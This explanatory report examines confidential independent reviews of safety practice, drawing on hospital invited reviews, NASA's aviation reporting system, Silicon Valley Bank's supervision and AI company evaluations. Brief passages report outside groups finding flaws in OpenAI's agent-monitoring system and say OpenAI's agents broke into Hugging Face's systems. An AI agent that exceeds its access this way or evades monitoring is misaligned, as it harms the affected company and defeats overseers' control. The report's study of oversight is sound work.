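# Confidential independent review of safety practice in high-risk organisations

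## What is a confidential independent review?

In a confidential independent review, outsiders examine an organisation's safety or security practice and report their full findings only to named recipients. Nuclear operators, hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies have undergone such reviews for decades, and since 2025 a few AI companies have admitted outside researchers on similar terms. These organisations do very different work, but a failure at any of them could harm many people who cannot inspect that work themselves.

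The people who judge whether high-risk work is safe enough to continue usually cannot see it themselves. A hospital board, for example, learns about surgery mainly from surgeons and their managers, who may be honest and still not notice or mention what is going wrong. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap at AI companies that have written their own rules for managing catastrophic risks. The staff who apply the rules know whether the company follows them, but customers, governments, senior managers and the board of directors may not.

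*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing everything would not close the gap, because many of the details that matter are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. The alternative is to show the confidential material to a few experts and restrict who reads what they write. Outsiders may also hear things that the board does not. Homewood and colleagues cite earlier research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from upper management. In Britain, a hospital can ask a medical royal college, the professional body for a branch of medicine, to send in outside clinicians for an "invited review". The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *A framework of operating principles for managing invited reviews within healthcare* makes these reviews confidential to encourage candour, the willingness of staff and managers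 to reveal faults to a reviewer. The expectation that confidentiality will make people more candid needs evidence.

In this report, the reviewed organisation is the body whose practice is being examined. The reviewer is the outside person or team that examines it and writes the findings. The overseer is the board, regulator, court, minister or legislature that receives the findings and can act on them. An overseer can be inside the reviewed organisation, as a board is, or outside it. The mandate is the written terms that set what the reviewer may examine, whom it may question and what it must deliver. The reporting line is the route by which the reviewer's findings reach the overseer.

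### One review from start to finish

In this invented case, a company runs a laboratory where staff handle dangerous viruses in sealed rooms. Sensors should sound an alarm if air starts to flow outwards. Every quarter the head of safety tells the board that staff have tested the sensors each month. After an accident at another laboratory, the board wants to know whether these reports are true.

The board hires three outside engineers and gives them a written mandate to examine how the company tested its alarms over the past two years. They may read any log or contract and question anyone, and must deliver a report to the chair of the board within ten weeks. Regulators commission reviews in a similar way. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a report on a financial firm from a "skilled person", such as an accountant, lawyer or technical specialist. Under its *SUP 5.4 Appointment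 and reporting process*, the FCA notifies the firm in writing of the purpose, scope and timetable. It normally talks to the firm first, partly to ask whether there is a better way to get the information.

The scope of a review depends on how the overseer words the mandate. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own rules, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the rules are good enough. The laboratory's board has ordered only a compliance review, so it has not asked the engineers whether monthly testing is frequent enough to be safe. Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to be able to adjust the scope as they go, partly because some important problems come to light only once the work has begun.

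The engineers first request the testing rules, the test log and the testing contractor's invoices. The log has 24 signed monthly entries, but the invoices cover 15 visits. If the company had withheld the invoices without a good reason, the engineers could have counted the refusal against it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend and as financial auditors already do.

The engineers learn the reason for the difference from interviews. A technician tells them that when the contractor could not come, the shift supervisor looked for a green light on the control panel and signed the log. Nobody set off a sensor. The technician had complained to the supervisor but to nobody more senior.

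In their draft, the engineers state that nine of the 24 tests did not take place and that the board's quarterly reports were therefore wrong. The company has two weeks to correct errors of fact. It produces calibration records showing that an in-house engineer did test the sensors in two of the nine months. The reviewers check the records and change nine to seven. The head of safety also asks them to replace the sentence about the quarterly reports with one about "opportunities to strengthen communication". She offers no new evidence, and they leave the sentence as it is.

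Most established procedures let the reviewed organisation comment on a draft. RCPCH, the British professional body for children's doctors, puts a draft through its own quality check and then sends it to the hospital for comments on factual accuracy. The lead reviewer must agree any amendments. GAO, the office that audits United States federal agencies for Congress, also obtains an agency's comments on a draft. This stage is necessary because reviewers make mistakes, but it also gives the organisation a chance to press for more favourable conclusions. HSJ, a trade journal for managers in England's National Health Service (NHS), quoted a critic of one review of maternity care who suspected that such pressure had changed the conclusions between drafts, although the underlying evidence had stayed the same. Brundage and colleagues would keep the organisation's objections on file and, where appropriate,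 include them in the final record, so that anyone allowed to read it can see how the reviewers answered them.

The final report, with recommendations, goes to the chair of the laboratory's board. Four months later, one of the engineers comes back, sets off the sensors herself and compares the new log entries with the new invoices.

Real reviews often stop short of such a test. The Royal College of Physicians, which reviews hospital medicine, calls the last stage of its reviews "closing the loop" in *Learning from invited reviews* (2022). The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health holds a meeting or teleconference with the hospital three to six months after the report to discuss progress, so the reviewers hear the hospital's own account of its repairs. In the summer of 2026, two nonprofit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents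 and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them that it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups said they had not verified the fixes, so on that point the overseer still relies on the people who do the work.

### Four meanings of "secret"

People call a review secret for quite different reasons, and an argument for one kind of secrecy may do nothing for another.

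*The existence of the review is hidden.* MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has guidelines on agents who take part in crimes. From 2014 an independent commissioner oversaw the use of these guidelines under a secret direction from the prime minister. The public could not read the terms of this oversight until March 2018, when the prime minister published a direction to the commissioner's successor, as IPCO's *Security Service guidelines on the use of agents* (2018) records. David Cameron, who as prime minister had written to the earlier commissioner, had considered the need for transparency and decided against disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *MI5 can authorise agents to commit crimes, tribunal told*. While such an arrangement stays hidden, nobody outside it can ask whether the reviewer is competent or whether the reviews take place at all.

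*The visit is unannounced.* This stops people tidying up before the inspectors arrive. The secrecy ends on arrival, and the inspectors can publish every finding afterwards. Under the inspection rules of OSHA (1971), the United States regulator of workplace safety, anyone who gives advance notice without authority faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. Even authorised notice normally comes no more than 24 hours ahead.

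The review is confidential in that only named recipients get the full findings, though the public may know that reviewers came, who sent them and what they examined. Homewood and colleagues list the options for disclosure outside the company: nothing, a bare acknowledgement that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report, or different versions for different readers. Brundage and colleagues favour the last option. They would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators, and let the company publish a summary that the reviewer attests is fair.

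In the OpenAI review, the company received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, removing sensitive information before a wider audience saw it. Some reviewers issue a redaction statement, in which they tell the public whether the removed material mattered to their conclusions. But The Straits Times reported that the reviewers in this case, METR and Redwood Research, could not independently disclose the redactions.

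*Findings kept from the public can still be shared with the organisation's own staff.* Homewood and colleagues suggest that employees could read a lightly redacted report if they sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is less risky for the company than publication. Without such access, the laboratory technician who explained the false entries might never learn whether anyone had acted on her account, and the next shift supervisor might not hear why a green light is not a test.

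### Other ways of checking

Several neighbouring practices also examine safety, and organisations often use them alongside a confidential review.

- Internal audit is checking by the organisation's own employees. Some AI companies have audit teams with a degree of independence from the product teams, which Brundage and colleagues consider too little to give credible assurance by itself.
- In a published regulatory inspection, an official body examines the organisation and reports to everyone. The Care Quality Commission, for example, publishes its reports on English hospitals. Publication serves public accountability, an obligation to explain and justify conduct to the public or its representatives, who can judge it and impose consequences.
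- Certification tests an organisation against a fixed standard and ends in a certificate. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, holds one for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security.
- Accident investigation starts from an event and works back to its causes. METR and Redwood Research did this after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes.
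- Whistleblowing begins with an insider who discloses a concern on his or her own initiative. In October 2026 a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote publicly that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026); OpenAI disputed his characterisation.

Confidential review can overlap with internal procedures and regulation. The Royal College of Physicians' *Invited reviews* presents confidential review as supporting a hospital's own procedures, not replacing them. It adds that a review may help establish whether a concern is serious enough to refer to the regulator. RCPCH's procedure also allows for a report to the regulators of doctors and hospitals.

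### The parts of independence

The laboratory's engineers were outsiders, but the company paid them and they might have wanted to be hired again. They may have been independent in some respects but not others, because independence depends on who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, what they can see, and who controls their conclusions.

National audit offices have worked these parts out in the most detail, since they examine the governments that fund them. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), a statement by their international association, INTOSAI, separately addresses secure appointment of the head, a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide what a report contains and when it appears, follow-up on recommendations, and adequate funding. The declaration describes its detailed provisions as an ideal that no audit office fully meets.

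In British financial regulation, a firm under review can appoint the reviewer, known as a "skilled person", with the approval of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), or the FCA can make the appointment itself. The firm pays in both cases. A reviewer appointed by the firm normally reports through the firm, which can comment in writing before the FCA receives the report, while a reviewer appointed by the FCA reports to it directly. In either case, the FCA may discuss the final report with the reviewer without the firm present.

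Who appoints the reviewer also affects whether people believe the result. HSJ reported that the whistleblowers in the maternity dispute saw a wider review as more independent because NHS England, the national body, had commissioned it. But a reviewer appointed by the right body can still have earlier ties to the organisation, so the FCA considers whether a candidate is detached enough. For instance, someone who helped to build a firm's information system may be the wrong person to judge it.

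Money can influence a reviewer even when the fee is fixed in advance. Brundage and colleagues point out that a reviewer may still expect future work, or continued access, to depend on favourable findings. Other professions commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. That limit would be hard to apply to the most advanced AI companies, because there are so few of them that each would probably supply a larger share of a reviewer's fees.

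Good access to a company does not make up for financial dependence on it. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic promises Accenture access comparable to an employee's, but it also pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide.

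Control of the conclusions can also be divided between the organisation and the reviewer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms OpenAI agreed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly.

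## Does secrecy get more faults found and repaired?

Even if confidentiality makes staff more candid, it also relieves managers of some pressure, because customers, journalists and legislators cannot demand the repair of a fault they have never heard of. Secrecy may therefore help reviewers to find faults while making it less likely that anyone repairs them. A simple formula puts the two effects together:

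*faults repaired = faults present × share found × share of those repaired*

In an example with invented numbers, an organisation has 100 faults. In a confidential review, staff speak freely and the reviewers find 60 of the faults. Managers repair 60% of those, or 36. In a public review, staff are more guarded and the reviewers find only 40, but managers know that outsiders are watching and repair 90% of those, which is also 36. The totals match because secrecy raises the share of faults found by half, and publicity raises the share of those repaired by the same proportion.

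### What tips the balance

A modest change in either the number of faults found or the share repaired breaks the tie. If confidentiality makes staff so candid that the reviewers find 70 faults, managers who repair 60% of them will repair 42. If managers repair only 40% of the original 60 because nobody is watching, they will repair 24.

Publicity can help most where managers would otherwise repair few faults. An organisation that repairs 30% of its known faults in private could in principle more than triple that rate under public pressure. One that already repairs 90% can raise its rate by only a ninth, so fewer faults would be repaired overall if publication led reviewers to find over 10% fewer of them.

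People who keep the findings to themselves can also apply pressure. Suppose a regulator reads the confidential report and can fine the organisation or close it. If that threat leads the organisation to repair 90% of the 60 faults, it repairs 54, more than in either case in the original example. Other companies in the same industry can also apply pressure privately, as nuclear operators do.

Staff candour matters less when a review relies on records and physical tests, unless guarded staff also stop writing things down. The engineers at the invented laboratory, for example, found the missing alarm tests in the paperwork before anyone had talked. What reviewers find and report also depends on who appoints and pays them, which researchers tested with auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

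The formula counts all faults equally, but 36 dead alarms are more dangerous than 36 missing labels, so a better version would weight each fault by the harm it could do. The weighting matters if confidential and public reviews find different faults. A technician might mention a missing label to anyone but admit only in confidence to signing for a test that was never done. If so, the extra faults that a confidential review finds would be among the worst.

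Publicity can also affect which faults managers repair first. A study supported by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, looked at Wisconsin physician groups whose results on measures such as breast cancer screening became public. The groups improved in many areas but said they could act on only some of the measures. If managers choose what looks worst in a newspaper, they may neglect a more dangerous fault that nobody measures.

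The formula also leaves out what other organisations could learn. Suppose four other laboratories have the same 100 faults, and each repairs a tenth of the faults it reads about. The public review's 40 findings would then lead to 16 more repairs, bringing its total to 52, compared with 36 for the confidential review. The number of faults could also change, since an organisation that expects publication may take more care to prevent them, or to hide them.

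### Getting pilots to report their mistakes

In 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Investigators discovered that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2016), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had heard about the near miss, but there was no method for passing the United pilots' experience to TWA and other airlines.

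The FAA began its own safety reporting programme in 1975 and promised immunity to people who reported hazards. Some feared that the immunity was not genuine, according to an official history quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). A pilot who reported straying from an assigned altitude would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licence.

In April 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA, which does not license or discipline pilots, receives each report, deletes anything that would identify the sender, analyses the rest and passes the results to the FAA and the aviation community. Reports of criminal offences instead go directly to the FAA and the Justice Department.

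The FAA also had to give up some of its power to punish. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, credits James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, with insisting on strong immunity for people who file reports, despite bureaucratic opposition. A NASA briefing cites the FAA circular that still restricts enforcement against them.

According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper from the engineering society SAE International, reports to the system grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, most of them from pilots. The system received its 500,000th report shortly before its 25th anniversary in April 2001, according to NASA's *ASRS*, which argues for confidential reporting. By July 2016 the system had received more than 1.3 million.

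Many people will describe hazards, including their own mistakes, when someone protects them. It is harder to say how much of this candour the protection produced, because nobody ran a second system without it for comparison, and air traffic and awareness of the scheme may also have changed over the decades. The contrast with the FAA's own programme, which also promised immunity, is suggestive. But that programme lasted only about a year, and the new system differed from it in more than one way, including who managed it.

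The reports are also poor evidence of how common faults are. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, advises caution about statistical claims based only on the number of reports. The 32,000 reports in a year might describe most of that year's dangerous events or a tiny fraction of them. A rise in reports could mean that flying had become more dangerous or that pilots had become more willing to report. SKYbrary also notes that many airlines now use flight data to detect unusual events and encourage crews to send the airline a written account, which may change what crews send to NASA.

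Inspectors have the advantage of choosing what to examine. If they pick 200 flights at random and find a serious error on ten, they can estimate that about 5% of flights have such errors, even if no pilot wants to talk. They could also test candour by taking flights on which the recorded data show a dangerous event and counting how many of the crews reported it. Repeating the count with and without a promise of confidentiality would show how the promise affects reporting, which a total of 1.3 million reports cannot show.

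Confidentiality hinders repair even in this system. The FAA and NASA evaluated the alert messages that warn the aviation community of hazards and found that the messages needed improvement. The SAE paper describes the limits that immunity and confidentiality impose as overriding factors in making progress. Once NASA has deleted a pilot's name, the people who must repair the hazard probably cannot easily ask the pilot for details.

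ASRS differs from the reviews described so far because NASA hides who reported a hazard but shares the hazard itself. Its success is therefore a good argument for protecting sources but a much weaker one for withholding findings. A review can sometimes share a finding without naming its source, too. The laboratory could disclose, without mentioning the technician, that seven of 24 alarm tests did not take place, although in a small laboratory the supervisor might guess who had talked.

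### What hospitals did when the public could read their scores

To study repair separately, researchers need organisations that all learn about their faults in the same way, but only some of which face publicity. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, came close to this in Wisconsin. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buys health care for their workers, published *QualityCounts*, a report on 24 hospitals around Madison. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected in areas including heart care and maternity, and listed the hospitals from best to worst. Copies went out with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent them to workers' homes.

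These 24 hospitals were in the public report because they lay in the Alliance's area. The researchers randomly assigned the other 98 general hospitals in Wisconsin to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. They then excluded seven hospitals with missing or inadequate data, leaving 115. The comparison between public and private reports is therefore weaker evidence than the randomised comparison between a private report and no report. The three groups were similar in size and performance at the start, but the 24 hospitals had dealt with the Alliance before, which could have made them more responsive.

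About nine months after the report came out, the researchers asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler then looked at deaths and complications over the two years after the report (*Hospital Performance Reports*, 2005). The table gives the main results for maternity care, where scores varied most.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
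| How hospitals entered the group | Location | Random assignment | Random assignment |
| Average number of improvement activities, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals that scored worse than expected at the start | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Share of these still worse than expected after two years | One in eight | Two-thirds | Almost two-thirds |

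The most revealing figures are on haemorrhage after delivery, which hospitals thought was a major reason for their low scores. Hospitals given a private report knew as much about their own performance as those in the public report, yet few of them were doing anything to reduce haemorrhage. The comparison covers only 34 hospitals, but the gap between the two groups is so wide that chance is unlikely to explain it.

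Seven of the eight low-scoring hospitals in the public report improved their rating, compared with a third of those with a private report. If those rates held generally, a confidential review would have to find more than two and a half times as many faults as a public one to get as many repaired. Eight hospitals are far too few for a reliable estimate.

A second analysis in the 2005 paper gave a less clear answer. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size and for differences in how much scores varied, hospitals with public reports and hospitals with private ones both improved more than those with no report, but the difference between public and private was not significant. This was mainly because one large hospital in the public report had got worse. Without it, average improvement was 0.69 for public reports, 0.37 for private reports and 0.10 for no report, and all the differences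 were significant. But it is risky to drop a hospital after seeing that its result does not fit the pattern, and this one had declined despite facing the same publicity as the others.

The researchers also asked how publicity worked. Across 2,234 hospital stays, they found no shift of patients from low-rated to high-rated hospitals. Wisconsin doctors usually worked with a single hospital, so changing hospitals would often have meant changing doctors too. Reputations did change, however. Before the report, 40% of people surveyed correctly identified low-rated hospitals. Soon afterwards, 63% of those who had seen or heard of the report could do so, and two years later 46% could. Hospitals had expected the report to affect their image but not their market share, so embarrassment seems to have mattered more than lost business.

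Public reporting also made managers angry. Those at the hospitals with the lowest public scores doubted the validity of the data most, but there was no such pattern among hospitals that received private reports. When researchers asked hospitals in the public report how their scores would improve, 62% mentioned work on quality, but 15% expected improvement only from changes in how staff coded cases. Better coding may correct real errors in the records, but it does not make care safer.

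Two features limit what these studies show about confidential reviews. The ratings came from records that hospitals already had to supply, so nobody needed to confide in a reviewer and publication could not reduce candour in the first round. The private reports also went only to the hospitals, so no regulator or other outside overseer used them to ask four months later what had changed. The studies therefore compare publicity with an absence of outside pressure, and a confidential review with a demanding overseer might do better than the private reports did.

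### Twelve months to avoid publication

American law on auditing uses publicity as a threat. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The PCAOB publishes what its inspectors find wrong with individual audits, without naming the audited companies. At first it withholds any criticism of a firm's quality control, meaning how the firm trains and supervises its auditors and catches their mistakes. The criticism stays confidential if the firm deals with it to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. Otherwise, the PCAOB can publish it.

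This arrangement is meant to combine the candour of a confidential review with the pressure of a public one. In the invented example, managers repaired 36 of the 60 faults that reviewers found in confidence. If the deadline led them to repair 80% instead, the total would rise to 48, and the public would hear about the other 12. But the promise to staff is weaker. An auditor who tells an inspector about poor supervision cannot be sure the criticism will remain private, because that depends on whether the firm's managers act.

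The deadline also gives the regulator wide discretion. A strict regulator will reject a new training manual that nobody follows, but a lenient one may accept it, and then the fault remains and the public never hears of it. Clients and investors cannot check the decision because they have seen neither the criticism nor the repair.

Some question how strict the PCAOB has been. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, accused the auditing industry of undermining its regulator from the start and said that auditors in practice follow rules they make themselves. The staff had spent 28 months investigating how KPMG audited three banks that collapsed in 2023. One firm's audits of three banks are too small a sample to show how often the 12-month deadline leads to real repairs, but they are a reason not to treat the regulator's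 satisfaction as proof of repair.

KPMG finished its audit of Silicon Valley Bank, one of the three, 14 days before the bank collapsed. According to the subcommittee's staff, KPMG did not acknowledge at least six factors it knew of that could threaten the bank's survival.

### Silicon Valley Bank: findings without repair

Government supervisors knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before the public did. In the United States, bank examiners normally send their findings to the bank in confidence, and the public learned what they had found at Silicon Valley Bank only because it failed. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, released a 114-page review along with confidential material that it does not usually make public (Insurance Journal, 2023).

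Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, while other banks under the Federal Reserve had around ten, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. These counts don't measure how serious each finding was, and they depend on what examiners choose to write up. Regulators still disagree about when a problem warrants a finding. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other federal agencies have finalised standards for "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that tell a bank to correct a problem.

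The most damaging weakness was in how the bank managed interest-rate risk. It had put much of its money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review, examiners noticed deficiencies in the bank's management of this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they had finished.

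On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's regulator closed the bank that day.

The formula's "share repaired" depends on several steps. An examiner who notices a weakness has to put it in a formal finding, senior staff have to back it, and the bank has to act. More than one of these steps failed at Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly observing weak risk management. The bank changed some assumptions in its risk models, which made the risks look smaller without removing them. Its board did not get adequate information from management and did not hold management to account.

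The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly blamed policy. After Congress loosened the rules for many banks in 2018, the Federal Reserve reduced its requirements for banks of this size and placed a heavier burden of proof on its examiners. The review concluded that this slowed them down and made them reluctant to pass problems upwards.

A later review by Starling, an outside advisory firm, disputes that explanation. Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, announced its first results, which were that staff knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the collapse. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Starling blamed confusion over who had the authority to decide and a longstanding culture in which some staff thought it safer to do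 nothing unless certain they were right. Starling rejected the idea that the delay was caused by the 2018 changes or by orders from Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision.

Neither review is as independent as one would like. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says that Federal Reserve staff carried out the 2023 review, quickly and with a limited scope. Starling is an outsider, but Senator Elizabeth Warren had called for an investigation into its hiring because of the firm's connections to Quarles, and accused the new review of trying to "rewrite history". Campbell's (2026) *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* explains that Starling's initial findings assess three earlier government reviews. When Bowman announced the findings, the Federal Reserve had not released Starling's full report, so outsiders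 could not check how the firm had reached them.

The two reviews agree about what examiners did. The 2023 review described them as too deliberative and too intent on gathering more evidence before acting, which is close to Starling's account of people who wanted to be certain. On either account, more candour would not have solved the main problem, because examiners already knew enough to demand repairs.

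This may be common in banking. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that American supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy and play an important part in making troubled banks admit losses, so confidential findings are useful. But if supervisors usually see a failure coming, getting them to act would achieve more than helping them find more problems.

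The Federal Reserve has tried to get findings acted on without publishing more. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* describes a new monthly report that takes unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. This should make findings less likely to stall unnoticed at middle levels of the organisation, but it will not help if the senior officials are reluctant to act.

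Publishing the findings in 2022 might have embarrassed Silicon Valley Bank into reducing its risks, as public embarrassment seems to have pushed Wisconsin hospitals to work on haemorrhage. But bad publicity can start a run on a bank, a risk that hospitals do not face. About 94% of the money in the bank was uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. Publication might have caused the same run a year earlier, or a smaller one that the bank could have survived.

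### When bank regulators had to publish their orders

American banks made the same argument in the 1980s. If a bank does not act on an examiner's private requests, its regulator can issue a formal enforcement order compelling it to correct its problems. Regulators had issued such orders since 1966 without publishing them at the time. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, proposed to make them public. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters it received were in favour, banks warned that disclosure could cause runs, and the proposal stalled. A wave of failures among savings banks then increased political support for disclosure, and in August 1989 Congress required regulators to publish their final orders.

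*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares the orders that regulators issued before and after the change. The secret orders were difficult to find. An earlier draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), explains that the researchers requested them under freedom of information law without success. Instead, they used the public notices that regulators issued after 1989 when they ended an older order, which showed which bank had been under the order and since when. This method misses any order that ended before the change took effect, so the researchers went back only four years before it. For a later version, they also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 from the National Archives.

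Regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner once their orders were public. The effect was stronger where more people read newspapers. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, which summarises a working version of the study, reports that regulators became 40% more likely to issue an order in places with higher news circulation and acted 31% faster. The researchers think regulators were worried about their reputations. Publication can therefore put pressure on the overseer as well as the reviewed organisation, which is directly relevant to Silicon Valley Bank, where the examiners hesitated.

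The law also changed what regulators looked at and wrote. They relied more on signals that the public could see, such as loans on which borrowers had stopped paying. Before the law, a bank with many bad loans was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with few. Afterwards, it was 1.75 times as likely. The 2019 draft reported a rise from 1.27 to 1.81, so the rise itself is more certain than its size. Regulators who fear criticism for missing publicly visible problems may spend less effort on those that only an examiner could find.

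The orders became 46% longer and contained more standard phrases. A reader needed another five and a half years of education to understand them. Reviewers who know the public will read their report may be tempted to protect themselves in the same way. If they do, publication reduces what the overseer learns, even when staff have been frank.

Publishing the orders had mixed effects on the banks. Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) found that banks under a published order lost uninsured deposits, especially if the press covered the order. Their capital and loan quality improved, which counts as repair. However, according to Chicago Booth, they were 36 to 45% more likely to fail than banks that received an order in secret, and they failed nearly nine months earlier.

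An earlier failure may limit losses if the bank was beyond rescue, but if it could have recovered, publicity destroyed a bank that a confidential order might have saved. The averages do not separate these two kinds of bank. The date also complicates the comparison, because the 1989 law was a response to a banking crisis and changed much else. Kleymenova and Tomy tested for the main rival explanations and still found the effect on regulators, but they describe an association.

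*Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, a separate paper by Kleymenova and Tomy, traced the withdrawn deposits mainly to neighbouring banks in the same and surrounding counties. It also found that deposits came back in the years after an order ended. The damage to a surviving bank's reputation can therefore be temporary, and depositors have a reason to care whether the regulator has lifted the order.

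The law covers only final orders. Examiners' findings that have not yet led to an order remain confidential, as Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings did until it was too late to fix the problems.

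## Who should appoint the reviewers, pay them and receive the report?

The examiners of Silicon Valley Bank worked for an agency that could punish the bank, yet many of their findings produced no change. A reviewer invited in by an organisation has less power. She can examine only what her mandate allows, and the people who receive her report decide what happens to it. Often those people are the managers whose work she judges, and they have also written the mandate, chosen her and agreed her fee.

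### What a mandate needs

The scope has to cover what the overseer wants to know, and the reviewer has to use a method that can find it out. If the mandate at the invented laboratory covers only alarm tests, the engineers have no reason to open the air filters, and a torn filter will stay in place even if everyone is honest. A scope can also include questions that the method can't answer. For example, two days of interviews can reveal that a ward is short of nurses, but not why particular patients died.

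Without a right to documents, the reviewer sees only what managers choose to show her and cannot find contradictions between records. The right should extend to records that other companies hold. In one case, a laboratory's log looked complete until engineers compared it with a contractor's invoices.

If managers choose the interviewees, they can leave out the night shift or a technician who complained. The reviewer then misses any fault that only those people know about, and may not realise that anyone was left out. She should be able to add names, including those of former staff, except when a crime may have been committed, because questioning a suspect can damage a later police investigation.

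Staff also need protection from retaliation, or they will tell the reviewer about worn-out equipment but not about the supervisor who signs false logs. Leaving out names does little to protect staff in a team of four, where managers can often guess who spoke. The mandate should therefore forbid retaliation and name someone outside the line of management to handle complaints about it.

Long notice of a review gives managers time to tidy up, and a short visit leaves no time to follow an unexpected lead. The reviewer also needs a deadline for the report. In *External Review of the RCPCH Invited Reviews Service*, Crisp, Jones and Mackereth-Hill (2021) found that the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health aimed to produce a draft report in three weeks but took 11 on average. Hospitals complained that by then the best moment for making changes had passed.

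A reviewer with no right to return cannot check whether anyone fixed the faults or whether the fixes work. Crisp and colleagues found that RCPCH did not always have the staff to hold its follow-up meetings. They recommended including the cost of follow-up in every review from the start, so that the hospital could not treat it as optional.

The last clause lets the reviewer take findings beyond the first recipient. Without it, she may know that people are in danger and have nobody else to tell, and she cannot find out whether a regulator already knows. The clause should specify which findings trigger it, how long the first recipient has to respond, who makes the decision and where the report goes next, because a vague power is of little use in a crisis. For example, it could require the lead engineer to call the regulator if the chair of the laboratory's board has not acted within 48 hours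 on a finding that air is leaking from a sealed room.

### Five possible recipients

Even under a good mandate, the report can go to someone who would rather not act on it. The table compares the main candidates. Its last column describes temptations, which a conscientious recipient may resist.

| Recipient | What it can order | What it has reason to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Immediate repairs, new procedures, discipline of staff | Its own mistakes; repairs that threaten a budget or a deadline |
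| Board committee | Action by managers, further reviews; through the full board, a change of chief executive | Faults in plans the board approved; findings that would alarm investors or regulators |
| Industry body | Usually nothing by law, though it can bring pressure from other members | Faults that most members share; findings against a powerful member |
| Regulator or court | Repairs, fines or closure, within its legal powers; a court can also appoint a monitor | Faults it overlooked or approved earlier |
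| Minister or legislature | A public inquiry, new money or, through legislation, new duties | Faults in its own policies; expensive repairs that few voters would notice |

Management should nearly always get the report because it can act fastest, but the danger is that nobody else will get it. Sending the report to recipients ranked as more powerful in the table does not guarantee action. Lady Justice Thirlwall, who chaired a public inquiry into the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, looked at three decades of recommendations from inquiries into the NHS. According to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, she found that most had not led to action and that there was no effective way to track them.

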